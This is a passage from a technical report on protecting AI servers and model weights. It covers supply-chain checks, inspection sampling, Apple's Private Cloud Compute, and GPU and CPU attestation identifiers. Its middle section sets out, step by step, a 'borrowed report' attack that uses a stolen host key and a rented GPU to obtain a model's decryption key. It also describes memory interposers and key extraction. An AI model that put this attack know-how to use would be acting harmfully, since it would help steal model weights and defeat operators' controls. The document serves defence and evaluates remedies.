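To guard against swapped parts, manufacturers usually sign a list of a server's parts before it leaves. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, calls its version a platform certificate. The certificate ties the list to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with a permanent key. A dealer cannot attach a good server's certificate to a different server, because the second server's TPM holds a different key. The dealer could move the TPM too, so Dell's server certificates also cover the identity of the management controller, a separate processor for running the machine remotely.

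In *Building Trust in Hardware*, McConnell explains how Intel's Transparent Supply Chain service makes signed lists of a machine's parts. McConnell manages the Intel facility that signs them. In the factory, the contractor that assembles the machine runs an Intel tool that records the manufacturer, model, version and serial number of each part. The contractor uploads the result, and Intel's facility signs it with a key belonging to the brand that ordered the machine. The buyer downloads the signed record and runs another tool that compares it with the delivered machine. If the owner later adds memory or updates firmware, the tool can record the change in a "delta" file for Intel's facility to sign, so that the next comparison does not raise a false alarm.

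The signature proves that nobody has changed the list since Intel signed it, but not that the list was accurate in the first place. The assembly contractor collects the data, so a dishonest contractor could fit a look-alike part and record it as the original.

Another weakness is the coverage of GPUs. McConnell names the GPU among the parts that a brand may specify, but leaves it out of the list of parts recorded for a typical laptop. Boyens and colleagues describe an Intel scan that covers the motherboard, processor, memory, drives, power supplies and network devices, but they don't mention GPUs either. A company buying AI servers should make sure its parts lists include every accelerator and network card.

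Checking components against a list cannot detect some kinds of tampering. A memory interposer has no serial number to report, and the module plugged into it still returns its own. Memory modules also store their identifying data unsigned in a small chip, so an attacker who substitutes a module can copy the old one's details into it. An accelerator is much harder to substitute because it can prove its identity with a certified key.

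Intel has begun to extend the record back into manufacturing. Its Assured Supply Chain programme uses a dedicated route through particular Intel sites and provides what Intel calls a digitally attestable chain of custody for each chip. At launch it covered only certain Core Ultra processors for laptops and desktops, although the Xeon processors that host accelerators would benefit more.

Buyers have to ask for this before they order, because the factory must record the parts while it has them. The US National Security Agency encourages government buyers to write platform certificates and an automated acceptance test into the purchase contract, according to WaterISAC's *NSA releases guidance acceptance testing supply chain risk management*. Buyers can also record their own baseline after delivery, but it would include any earlier tampering.

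### Testing a server on arrival

Boyens and colleagues built and tried their receiving procedure on laptops and ordinary servers from several manufacturers. They did not include accelerators. An operator of AI servers could combine their steps with the accelerator's own attestation:

1. Start the server from a temporary test system, loaded over an isolated network, instead of from its own disk.
2. Check the signature on the factory certificate and follow the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root.
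3. Challenge the server to prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate.
4. Measure the firmware of the host and of each accelerator, and compare the results with the manufacturers' reference values.
5. Read the current inventory of parts and compare it with the factory's list.
6. Record the server as accepted only if every step succeeds.

Dell's tool follows steps 2, 3 and 5 and needs no network connection, which suits a closed receiving room. If the signature, the certificate chain or the key challenge fails, the tool stops before it checks the parts inventory. When a part differs, it logs what the factory installed and what the server contains now. The researchers' test environment for HPE servers automatically adds a machine to the asset inventory once the machine passes.

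Step 4 should come before step 5 because the inventory relies on the machine's own firmware, which could return the expected serial numbers if it had been altered. A failure on the receiving bench does little harm because the server has not yet had access to a model or the production network.

Checking is easier when parts can authenticate themselves. Seagate supplied the project with hard drives that prove their origin and attest to their firmware using certificates traceable to Seagate, so an inspector does not have to rely on a serial number alone.

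The NIST guide covers only protections that the buyer can verify electronically. It also warns that some of its tools are proofs of concept and that adopters will find gaps. An operator that followed the guide exactly would still not notice an interposer.

### Seals, images and sensors

Physical checks have to fill that gap. The shipper can close each crate with numbered seals, photograph them, attach a tracker and send the seal numbers by a separate route, so that someone who steals the crate in transit cannot also alter the record. The receiving staff then compare the seal numbers and check the tracker's log for unexplained stops. Fitting an interposer can take only minutes, so even a short stop is reason enough to open the server. An intact seal is weaker evidence than a broken one, because a skilled attacker may be able to replace the seal or open and reclose it.

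Inside the case, the memory sockets deserve the closest inspection. A technician who removes a memory module should be able to see an interposer, but a more patient attacker could build the same circuitry into the module or the board. Detecting that requires detailed images, or X-rays for the inner layers, and a trustworthy reference to compare them with.

The best reference is an image of the same board taken at the factory. Without one, inspectors can compare the boards in a delivery with each other and pull out any that differ. This won't work if an attacker altered all the boards in the same way, because none will stand out. Flashbots points out this flaw for chips, and it applies equally to boards.

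Tamper sensors monitor hardware while it is unattended. HP's TamperLock, which Boyens and colleagues used on laptops, detects the removal of the cover, can lock the machine, and records the event in hardware for an administrator to read later. Such a sensor is useful in freight only if the manufacturer arms it before shipping and it keeps working without mains power. It is also useful after installation, when a technician could fit an interposer to a server that has already passed inspection. Repairs will trigger it too, so someone has to match each event to a work order.

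### How many boards to inspect

Software can compare component lists on every server. Opening a server and imaging its board takes a person's time, and few operators will do it a thousand times. The usual compromise is to inspect a random sample. If a delivery of $N$ boards contains $k$ altered ones and the operator inspects $n$, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

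where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ boards from $N$. Take 1,000 boards with 5 altered, and inspect 100. Each altered board has about a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so all five escape with probability of roughly $0.9^5$, or 59%. The inspection finds at least one about 41% of the time. The table gives other cases, assuming that the inspection never misses an altered board.

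| Altered boards in 1,000 | Chance that inspecting 100 finds one | Inspections needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 20 | 88% | 138 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 57 |

Sampling works well against carelessness and fraud on a large scale, and will almost certainly catch a distributor that mixes counterfeit parts into one server in twenty. But an attacker who wants model weights needs only one altered server to receive the decryption key. Sampling is a poor defense against this, because finding a single altered board with 95% confidence means inspecting nearly all of them.

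Finding one altered board also doesn't mean the rest of the delivery is unaltered. An operator that inspects 450 of 1,000 boards can expect to find about two of the five altered ones and miss about three among the boards it hasn't opened, so a single discovery is a reason to inspect every board. If inspectors overlook one in five of the altered boards they examine, the 41% chance of detection falls to about 34%.

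A mediocre check of every board can be more likely to find tampering than an excellent check of a few. If a quick look inside the case catches an altered board only half the time, applying it to all 1,000 servers will find at least one of the five altered boards about 97% of the time, provided that its failures are independent. They are not independent if the check cannot detect the alteration at all. Comparing component lists, for example, will never reveal an interposer, so the quick check has to include lifting out the memory modules.

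The sample must also be unpredictable, because a supplier who knows which crates the inspectors will open can put clean boards in them. The operator should therefore choose the sample after delivery. Flashbots suggests assigning chips at random to buyers as well as inspectors, so that nobody can target a particular customer with an altered chip.

An operator can do something similar inside its own data centre. If it needs 50 of the 1,000 servers for its most valuable model, it can pick them at random after delivery and inspect every one. This takes half the effort of the 100-board sample, and only inspected servers receive that model's key. The other 950 get the checks that take less effort, and they run less sensitive work.

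### How Apple checks its servers

Apple has published more than most operators about how it checks servers for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests too demanding for its phones and laptops. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that nobody should be able to target a particular user's data without attacking the whole system, even if they can physically tamper with servers in the supply chain.

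Before a server leaves the factory, Apple inventories its components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes this account from Apple and objects that the process requires a lot of trust. Arcium sells a competing approach to private computing, so it has an interest in criticising Apple's, but the objection is reasonable.

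A server gets the certificate that lets users' devices send it data only after these checks. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), from an audit Apple commissioned, describes this step. Apple issues the certificates in a scripted procedure called a ceremony, which may cover thousands of servers at a time. Staff from three separate teams must take part, and they first confirm that they have an approved version of the software that runs the ceremony. The software then applies five checks to each server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. The process includes comparing each server's software measurements with a public log of approved versions. The devices that sign the certificates stay offline, and the software checks that they have not issued any outside a ceremony.

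EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This is useful evidence that Apple follows its own procedure, but EY did not test physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix or NEXTDC, which run the buildings where some of the servers are kept. Apple instead reviews those companies' audit reports once a year. EY also restricts the intended users of its report to Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and Apple's enterprise customers, so other readers may not rely on it.

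Flashbots describes Apple's approach as vertical integration, in which one company controls manufacturing, provisioning and operation. It criticises this approach because no independent party can verify the result. Outside researchers can examine the software, which Apple publishes, but for the hardware they have to trust Apple, its observer and its auditor. Publishing the factory images would help only a little, since a remote user could not tell whether a picture showed the server handling their request.

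Other operators will find the process hard to copy. Apple designs the chip and oversees the manufacturing, so it already has the images and records needed for a later inspection. A company that buys NVIDIA accelerators in another firm's servers has these only if its contract provides for them.

Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) says that the company guards against supply-chain attacks there with an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the fleet. People can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection. The ledger records which machines belong to the fleet, but whether each was intact when it was added depends on earlier checks.

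A component list can stay useful after delivery, as it does in Apple's attestation service for its own devices. According to Apple, the service looks up the device's manufacturing record and checks the identifiers of the device's parts against it. If the record is missing or the identifiers differ, the service produces no attestation. A server manufacturer could offer the same check each time a machine requested a model key, which would detect swapped parts without a scheduled inspection.

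### Second-hand and grey-market hardware

Accelerators are expensive, and buyers who cannot get them from authorised dealers may turn to the grey market, where other sellers offer genuine products. Some of these products are surplus stock or come from bankrupt companies, and some have been smuggled past export controls. Used and grey-market machines are a problem for confidential computing because the buyer cannot establish who has had them.

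Which chip is at risk matters more than the age of the machine. An earlier owner of an Intel server had as long as they liked to extract the processor's key. Nobody has published a comparable attack on a data-centre GPU, so a used accelerator is a smaller risk than the used host around it. An operator who can only get used accelerators could install them in new hosts with a known history, and keep used hosts away from valuable model weights and other people's data.

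A factory-signed component list helps less with used servers than with new ones. The buyer can use it to check that the parts are still the original ones, but not to find out where the server has been. Legitimate upgrades will also appear as differences, and the buyer can't tell whether they are legitimate unless the earlier owner had them signed.

Earlier owners may also leave settings behind. Edery and colleagues list an attacker who adds or replaces the keys a device uses to verify firmware, including while a new owner is taking control of it. Someone receiving a used server should reset its ownership, replace every firmware image with a copy from the manufacturer, and attest the result before connecting the machine to anything.

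Boyens and colleagues describe an invented case in which a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. Managers want no downtime, so staff install the machines at night and at weekends with help from the reseller's technicians. The servers run 25% slower than the old ones and start contacting foreign addresses. The reseller then discovers counterfeit parts in its own warehouse, and a security firm finds malware in the servers. The example is plausible because the reseller was honest and the hurry removed the one point at which someone might have checked the servers, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

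### Relying less on the manufacturer

Every check so far relies on trusting the manufacturer for the reference values, the component list, or the certificate that identifies a chip as genuine. If the manufacturer's staff copied keys, or a government forced the company to add a hidden circuit, the chips would still pass the buyer's inspections. Some researchers want to reduce this dependence by letting outsiders inspect chips and ensuring nobody at the factory knows a chip's key.

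The work on keys is further along in theory. A chip can generate its own key from electrical noise, and its designers can leave out any connection that would let somebody else write one. Flashbots points out that the operator could trigger key generation after delivery, when everyone earlier in the supply chain has lost access. Another method uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. No foundry can make two identical copies, so each chip derives a different key, which it can recreate whenever needed. In a good design, cutting into the chip to read the key would change these variations and destroy the key. Flashbots recommends combining both methods so that an attacker would have to defeat two keys.

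These designs would stop a provisioning facility from keeping copies of root keys, but someone still has to certify which public keys belong to real chips, and a dishonest certifier could approve a key held in ordinary software. A better root key also would not have stopped TEE.fail, which took a key from memory traffic. Flashbots accepts that the claims about tamper resistance need much more testing on open designs.

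Inspectable designs face commercial obstacles as well as technical ones. To check a chip, an inspector needs the layout that the foundry was supposed to print. Foundries treat their process details as trade secrets, and their confidentiality agreements usually prevent designers from publishing layouts. According to Flashbots, the most advanced openly documented process in 2024 was 130 nanometres, while the leading foundries were at about 2 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much. A process that old would be impractical for an AI accelerator.

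OpenTitan, Cramium and Tropic Square have developed chips whose designs are partly public. Researchers can look for mistakes in the published logic, but they cannot compare a finished chip with its layout because the layout stays secret. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could show the layout to a small committee, which would confirm that a reference image matches the public design. Some people would doubt the result if the foundry chose the committee.

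Inspecting the finished chip is hard even with a good reference. The most reliable method shaves the chip away layer by layer under an electron microscope. It can find very subtle changes, but it destroys the chip, so again only a sample can be tested, and no chip in service has been. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes a way to examine chips after they have been assembled into a product. Infra-red light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show roughly how densely the transistors are packed.

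The pictures are too coarse to show individual transistors on a modern chip, but Flashbots argues that they could still reveal some hidden circuits. A circuit triggered by a secret 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors for the comparison alone. Smaller changes would go undetected. The method also requires the back of the chip to be bare, which rules out some coatings that protect against physical attack. On an installed accelerator, somebody would first have to remove the cooling.

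None of this lets outsiders verify an accelerator bought today. In the meantime, an operator can avoid depending on one manufacturer. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple's software attestation on Google Cloud uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A stolen key or a dishonest employee at one vendor should therefore not be enough to forge the attestation.

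## Identifying an accelerator and the server it sits in

When a server passes inspection, the operator has to record which machine passed, in a form that a remote verifier can check later. The record needs an identifier for the accelerator and another for the host's processor, and neither is useful if a different chip can claim it. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all provide identifiers that are hard to copy. It is harder to show a remote verifier that a particular GPU is plugged into a particular host. Chuang and colleagues exploited this when they passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer.

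### Labels, software and keys

The simplest identifier for a piece of hardware is the serial number on its label. Staff can use it to match a delivery to an invoice, but anyone with a label printer can copy it. It usually identifies the board or module, so it can stay the same when somebody replaces the chip.

Software can also report an identifier. An NVIDIA driver returns a UUID, a long number meant to be unique to each GPU. Anyone who controls the software that relays this number can substitute another. A UUID is good enough for an operator counting its own GPUs, but it proves little to an outsider who doesn't trust the operator.

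A secret key is a better identifier because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. An attacker who copies the chip's certificate still can't impersonate the chip without the key stored in its silicon.

### NVIDIA's device key and its certificates

NVIDIA burns an identity key, which it calls the Device Identity Key, into each GPU. Gu and colleagues describe this key as unique and immutable, and found evidence that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The Device Identity Key certifies an attestation key, which is less permanent because the GPU derives it from its fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware.

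A register of GPUs should list the public half of each device key, which is in the Device Identity Certificate, because the device key does not change. An update to the measured firmware should produce a new attestation key, so a register that listed attestation keys would reject healthy GPUs after routine maintenance.

The GPU supplies only the certificates for the attestation key and the device, and the driver supplies the rest of the chain. Confirming that the chain leads to NVIDIA shows only that a genuine GPU responded. The verifier must read the device certificate to identify which GPU it was.

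Intel Trust Authority can check an Intel host and its NVIDIA GPUs together (Intel, 2026). Its client software collects each GPU's signed report, certificate chain and firmware version. The service returns the status of the chain but not the certificates, so an operator that wants to register device keys should save the chain when it collects the evidence.

### The fields a verifier receives

NVIDIA's verification service checks the raw report and returns a set of claims, which are named fields with values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU in version 3.0. The following matter most for identifying the chip that produced the report and deciding whether to accept it.

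| Field | What it gives | What an operator should require |
|---|---|---|
| ueid | An identifier for the GPU | A value in the register |
| hwmodel | The chip design, such as GB100 | The model recorded at delivery |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | True |
| dbgstat | Whether debugging facilities are on | Disabled |
| Certificate status | Valid, expired, invalid or revoked | Valid |
| Online certificate status | Good, revoked or unknown | Good, with a fresh and correctly signed response |
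| Firmware match | Whether the firmware identity in the certificate agrees with the report | True |
| Nonce match | Whether the report answers this verifier's challenge | True |

Only the ueid distinguishes one GPU from another of the same model. Intel's sample result covers two Blackwell GPUs with the same model, firmware versions and settings but different ueids.

A verifier can easily ignore the ueid field. Intel recommends that policies mainly check a single pass-or-fail value covering up to eight GPUs. That value is true for any genuine GPU in an approved state, whoever owns it. To enforce a register, the operator has to write a rule that looks up each GPU's entry and compares its ueid with the register.

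In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If NVIDIA's real certificates have similar dates, a key stolen from a GPU will work until NVIDIA revokes it.

A smaller problem is that version 1.0 of the claims included the GPU's UUID, which versions 2.0 and 3.0 leave out. An operator whose register identifies GPUs by UUID would have to match each UUID to a ueid or a device key before upgrading.

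### Whether a ueid is unique and permanent

A register entry is reliable only if each chip has a unique identifier that repairs do not change. NVIDIA guarantees neither property in its list of claims. It defines ueid as "Universal Entity Id", gives its type as string, and does not explain how it assigns the value.

NVIDIA took the ueid field from a standard for attestation tokens by the IETF, an internet standards body. That standard includes rules for creating ueids and has a separate field for "semipermanent" identifiers, which suggests that a ueid is meant to be permanent.

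Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have also drafted a common format for attestation results that cover an Intel host and its GPUs. The sample in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) attaches the ueid to a security processor inside the GPU, which would make the ueid a property of the chip rather than of its board.

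Samples are weak evidence, though, because they can contain placeholders and errors. The ueid in the draft is a placeholder that counts from 1 to 15, and the same sample labels the GPU as a Hopper chip in one field and a Blackwell chip in another. Some of NVIDIA's own definitions are also out of date. According to its list, only Ampere or Hopper GPUs pass one of the checks, but a Blackwell GPU passes it in Intel's sample.

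The most likely reading is that each GPU has its own ueid and keeps it for life. If so, replacing a fan or a power component should not change the ueid, but replacing the GPU module should. An operator shouldn't rely on that reading to protect its most valuable model. It can identify the GPU by its device key, keep the ueid as a convenient label, and read both before and after the first few repairs to see whether they change. A large buyer could also ask NVIDIA to state the rule in writing.

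### Naming the host

Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for each server platform, and this is the key that TEE.fail extracted. The certificate contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a 16-byte number specific to the machine's processor hardware. Intel changes the key when the platform's security version changes, but the PPID stays the same, so it is a suitable register entry. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose has no standard field for the PPID. It has a separate Platform Instance ID, which Intel's platform setup process generates and which is more useful for proving ownership to outsiders. A verifier that receives only the processed result would therefore need the original certificate to look up a PPID.

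AMD puts a chip identifier in the attestation report. By default, the processor signs the report with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from its firmware version and a secret unique to the chip. A firmware update therefore changes the VCEK, as it does NVIDIA's attestation key, so the register should hold the chip identifier rather than the key.

AMD also lets a cloud provider conceal which processor a customer is using. The provider can sign reports with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which comes from a seed that AMD maintains rather than from the chip's own secret. A separate setting replaces the chip identifier with zeros. enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement* compared reports from the three largest clouds and found that Microsoft and Google used the VCEK and showed the identifier, while Amazon used the VLEK and hid it. enclaive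 sells confidential-computing software and based its comparison on AMD's January 2025 specification, so a customer should check a current report before relying on these findings.

A provider may have good reasons to hide the identifier, which could let customers count the provider's servers or work out when two virtual machines share a processor. But a customer who sees only zeros can't check the chip against a list or tell whether a suspicious report came from the same machine as an earlier one. The provider can still keep an internal register, but the customer has to trust it to do so.

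| Identifier | Where a verifier finds it | What an impostor needs | Survives a firmware update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Label on the board or case | A copied label | Yes |
| GPU UUID | Driver | Control of the software that reports it | Normally |
| NVIDIA device key | Device Identity Certificate | The secret fused into the GPU | Yes |
| NVIDIA attestation key | Attestation certificate | The same fused secret, or the derived key | Not if the measured firmware changes |
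| Intel PPID | Certificate for the processor's key | The certified key, which TEE.fail extracted | Yes |
| AMD chip identifier | Attestation report, unless the provider hides it | The chip's signing key | Yes |

### Accelerators other than NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

Much less public documentation exists for other accelerators. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for IPUs (Graphcore's AI chips) and neural processing units. They observe that such designs generally allow more freedom to change the hardware. But a buyer cannot learn from a research design what identity a particular product on sale has.

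Verification software also mainly supports NVIDIA's accelerators. Intel has validated its combined service with NVIDIA's H100 and B200. *C8s* (2026) is a design for running confidential workloads under Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. It accepts either Intel or AMD hosts but supports only NVIDIA's GPUs. An operator with another make of accelerator would need the manufacturer's certificate chain and reference values, and would probably have to write much of the verifier.

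Many GPUs on rental marketplaces, particularly consumer and workstation cards, offer no attestation. A customer can read the model name and UUID that the software reports, but the provider controls that software. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) try to identify such cards by measuring how they behave.

### How an attacker borrows a GPU's report

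Even a perfect name for the GPU and a perfect name for the host leave a gap, because a verifier receives the two names in separate pieces of evidence. An attacker who has stolen a host's key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could exploit this gap with a rented GPU:

1. The attacker asks a key service for a model's decryption key, and the service replies with a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a GPU in confidential mode, which they have rented elsewhere. The GPU returns a fresh report with a valid signature.
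3. The attacker writes a CPU report describing the approved virtual machine and signs it with the stolen key.
4. The key service receives two valid reports that answer its nonce, and releases the model key.
5. The attacker decrypts the model on an unprotected computer. The rented GPU has done nothing except sign.

A genuine confidential virtual machine would not accept a substituted GPU. Its driver sets up a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, in which the GPU can prove its identity by signing its side of the exchange. On an H100, the driver and the GPU then derive 44 keys from their shared secret and use them to protect commands, data and error messages.

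If the host's operator connects an impostor device in place of the GPU, the device cannot complete an authenticated exchange because it has no certified key. If it relays the messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere, that GPU gets the session keys and the impostor receives only encrypted traffic. The connection would be slow, but the data would stay protected.

In the borrowed-report attack, there is no confidential virtual machine and no honest driver to detect the attack. The verifier never sees the session between driver and GPU. It infers that the session exists from the CPU's report, which shows that approved software is running, because that software would have refused a GPU it couldn't authenticate. This inference fails once the attacker can forge the CPU's report. *C8s* calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" for this reason, and Gu and colleagues similarly warn that a compromised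 virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

The GPU accurately reports that it is genuine and in confidential mode, but its report contains nothing about the CPU or virtual machine on the other end. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of such proxy attacks, in which an attacker combines valid attestations from different machines and presents them as one system.

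### What the proposed remedies prove

Vendors and researchers have proposed several ways to connect a GPU's identity to its host or surroundings. Most of them work well unless someone steals the host's key, after which they provide much weaker evidence of that connection.

| Evidence | While the host's key is safe | After theft of the host's key |
|---|---|---|
| GPU report inside the CPU report | The approved virtual machine obtained this GPU's report | A genuine GPU somewhere answered the nonce |
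| Direct device assignment with an encrypted link | The GPU has a protected connection to this virtual machine's memory | A genuine GPU somewhere is in the required mode |
| GPU-to-switch connections | The GPUs belong to one connected group | The same, but the group may be in a rented server |
| Timing measurements | The GPU behaves like the one measured earlier | Somebody has measurements of that GPU |
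| Host and GPU registered as a pair | The registered GPU is working with its registered host | The registered GPU answered, but perhaps not for its host |

### Combining the CPU's and GPU's reports

Combined attestation is the most widely available remedy today, but the term covers different arrangements. In Intel's version, the client collects evidence separately from the virtual machine and the GPU driver. Intel's service checks the CPU evidence, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one signed token.

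A single token can cover a CPU and a GPU in different machines. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a local or remote server, provided that the GPU and its driver are on the same server. A verifier that needs both chips to be in the same chassis has to get that assurance from another source.

On their Targon platform, Patidar and colleagues place the GPU's report inside the CPU's. An Intel report has a 64-byte field for data that the virtual machine chooses, which can hold a hash of a larger document. The CPU's signature then covers the GPU evidence, so a dishonest host cannot swap in another GPU's report before the evidence reaches the verifier.

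An attacker with a stolen key can hash the borrowed report, put the hash in that field of a forged CPU report, and sign the forgery. Reversing the order, by using a hash of the virtual machine's public key as the GPU's nonce, doesn't help either. The GPU's signature would then cover the virtual machine's identity, but a GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, and the attacker can send it a hash of any key.

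Kostal and colleagues' draft includes an optional field stating whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with the values true, false and unknown. This is useful because it makes a verifier address a point that other formats leave open. But the draft does not specify what test the verifier must perform before answering "true", and their July revision left the definition unchanged, so two verifiers could give the same answer based on very different evidence. An operator should ask how its verifier decides, and treat "unknown" as a refusal.

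The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after attestation and that the GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The second assumption excludes many large models because they have to run across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe Blackwell systems that encrypt NVLink so that GPUs can exchange confidential data safely.

### Direct device assignment

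Direct device assignment gives the GPU controlled access to a virtual machine's private memory, so that data can skip the staging area. The industry standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), and TDX Connect is Intel's implementation. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Trusted software on the host's processor authenticates the GPU and agrees keys with it.
2. The processor and the GPU use those keys to encrypt the PCIe link between them.
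3. The GPU locks its configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
4. The virtual machine checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then accepts or rejects it.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read and write its private memory.

Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that pass between an H100 and its driver through the staging area. The contents were encrypted, but most of the information about each command was not. A malicious host could see which operations were taking place and could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the unprotected fields. They also recorded 4,394 memory transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size. Moving the buffers into private memory over an encrypted link would limit much of what the host can see and change, although timing could still reveal some information.

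TDISP also strengthens the connection between a GPU and an honest host, because the processor's trusted software helps authenticate the GPU. But a remote verifier learns about this mainly from the CPU's report, so an attacker with the host's key can falsely claim that a TDISP connection exists.

The GPU's evidence can narrow the attacker's options slightly. Kostal and colleagues include a field that states the purpose of a GPU's report, which distinguishes TDISP from the older staging-area method and from checks made through a server's management system. A verifier that requires TDISP would reject a report obtained in another mode, so the attacker would have to rent a GPU in a server that uses TDISP, which may cost more or take longer to find.

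Future GPUs could include the identity of the CPU they are connected to in their signed reports. A report from an ordinary rented server would then name the wrong CPU, and the verifier would notice. This would make the attack harder but not impossible. The GPU would have to recognise the CPU by some key, and an attacker who had stolen that key could pose as the CPU. To do so, they would need a GPU that they could connect to their own equipment, rather than one in somebody else's data centre.

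### Connections between GPUs and switches

In servers with many GPUs, NVLink traffic passes through switch chips. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's attestation claims has an optional field that lists a GPU's physical connections to those switches. Switch equipment can also attest. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch system, each attesting part has a secret identity key and a certificate chain leading to NVIDIA.

A verifier can use the connection lists to check that all the GPUs in a job are in the same server. If seven GPUs report connections to one set of switches and the eighth reports connections to another, the eighth is probably in a different server. An attacker therefore can't pass off single GPUs in different places as a group in one server.

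This check depends on keys in the GPUs and switches, so it still works after someone steals the host's key, but it doesn't establish who controls the host. An attacker can briefly rent a complete eight-GPU server and use all eight of its reports, which will be consistent with one another.

### Recognising a chip by its timing

Alpay and Alpay propose a method that needs no key from the manufacturer. A program on the GPU measures how many clock cycles each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory. These times vary with the distances and routes inside the chip, so together they form a map. The customer records this map once and compares later measurements with it.

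The map stayed very stable on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, during six hours under full load. Across 358 snapshots, the typical variation for a processing unit was 0.09 cycles, and the correlation between each snapshot and the first never fell below 0.9997. The method also distinguished chip designs. On a B200, which contains two pieces of silicon, the program divided the 148 processing units into two groups of 74 and found that reads between the groups took 30 cycles longer. An older V100 had no such division. A customer could use these differences to catch a provider that charged for one model and supplied another.

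The evidence on telling individual chips apart is weaker. A classifier assigned every processing unit to the right chip, but the two chips were different products, the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which has 18 more processing units. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that timing can separate two chips of the same model. An operator with a thousand identical B200s would need to see that claim tested on chips of that model, including after firmware updates and repairs.

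The larger difficulty is how the measurements reach the verifier. Alpay and Alpay pack them into what they call a topology certificate:

$$C = H(\text{source}) \,\|\, H(\text{config}) \,\|\, H(S) \,\|\, H(R) \,\|\, M$$

Here $H$ is a hash, $S$ is a summary of the measurements, $R$ is the archive of raw data, and $M$ contains the decision rule and details of the device. The hashes reveal any later change to the data. But the formula includes no nonce and no signature from the GPU, so it doesn't show that the program ran on that chip today. Anyone who has measured the chip before can produce another certificate by reusing the same map and adding a little noise.

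Alpay and Alpay argue that a substitute GPU cannot reproduce the original's timing map. This is reasonable if the customer's own program really runs on the substitute, but an attacker with a stolen host key can forge the evidence that it ran and submit recorded timings. A timing map is therefore hard to mistake for another chip's but easy to copy. Alpay and Alpay regard the manufacturer's attestation as stronger where it is available, and their method makes most sense for rented cards that have none.

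### Registering the host and its GPUs as a pair

The operator knows which GPUs are in which server because its staff installed them. It can list each host's PPID or AMD chip identifier with the device keys of its GPUs, and a verifier would then accept only the combinations on the list. The chips do not have to prove that they are physically connected, because the list relies on the operator's own knowledge of the installation.

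An attacker with a key from an unlisted host fails immediately. An attacker who has stolen a listed host's key also needs a report from a GPU that belongs to that host, so a GPU rented from another company won't work. The attacker has to reach that host every time a verifier issues a new nonce.

How hard it is for an attacker to obtain a particular GPU depends on who may use the server. If the operator rents its GPUs to the public, the attacker might get the right one by renting machines until it turns up. The operator can prevent this by keeping the servers that handle its most valuable model out of the rental pool. It should also log which virtual machine has each GPU at all times. If a key service receives a report from a GPU that is switched off or in use by another customer, someone should investigate.

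Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence from a third chip, the server's TPM, to show that a virtual machine is running in a particular chassis. An attacker would then have to obtain another key, but the verifier would need a trustworthy record of which TPM belongs to which server.

Pairing creates work for the operator because technicians move GPUs between servers during repairs, and every move makes two entries wrong until somebody corrects them. An operator under pressure to restore service may be tempted to accept any listed GPU in any listed host, which would remove the check on which server a GPU is in.

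It also cannot stop an attacker who has taken control of a listed server and extracted its key, because the attacker can send the server's own GPUs any nonce and get back a signed report.

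## Keeping the register of authorised chips and enforcing it

Once an operator can identify its chips, it needs a register that stays accurate as technicians move and replace hardware, and a key service that refuses to release keys to any machine not in the register. Most of this work is ordinary record-keeping, but the people who do it control which machines can access the model's weights.

### What one entry contains

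The register has an entry for every accelerator and every host. This invented example is for one GPU.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Public half of the GPU's device key | Recognising the chip when it attests |
| Host identifier | PPID or AMD chip identifier of the host's processor | Checking that the GPU and host belong together |
| Site and rack | Building 2, rack 6, slot 3 | Finding the chip and noticing if it moves |
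| Source of purchase | Server maker, order 4471, delivered 3 March | Tracing other chips from a bad delivery |
| Inspection result | Passed on 5 March, two inspectors | Recording who checked the chip, and when |
| State | Active | Deciding whether the chip may receive keys |
| Expiry | 5 March next year | Making somebody check the chip again |

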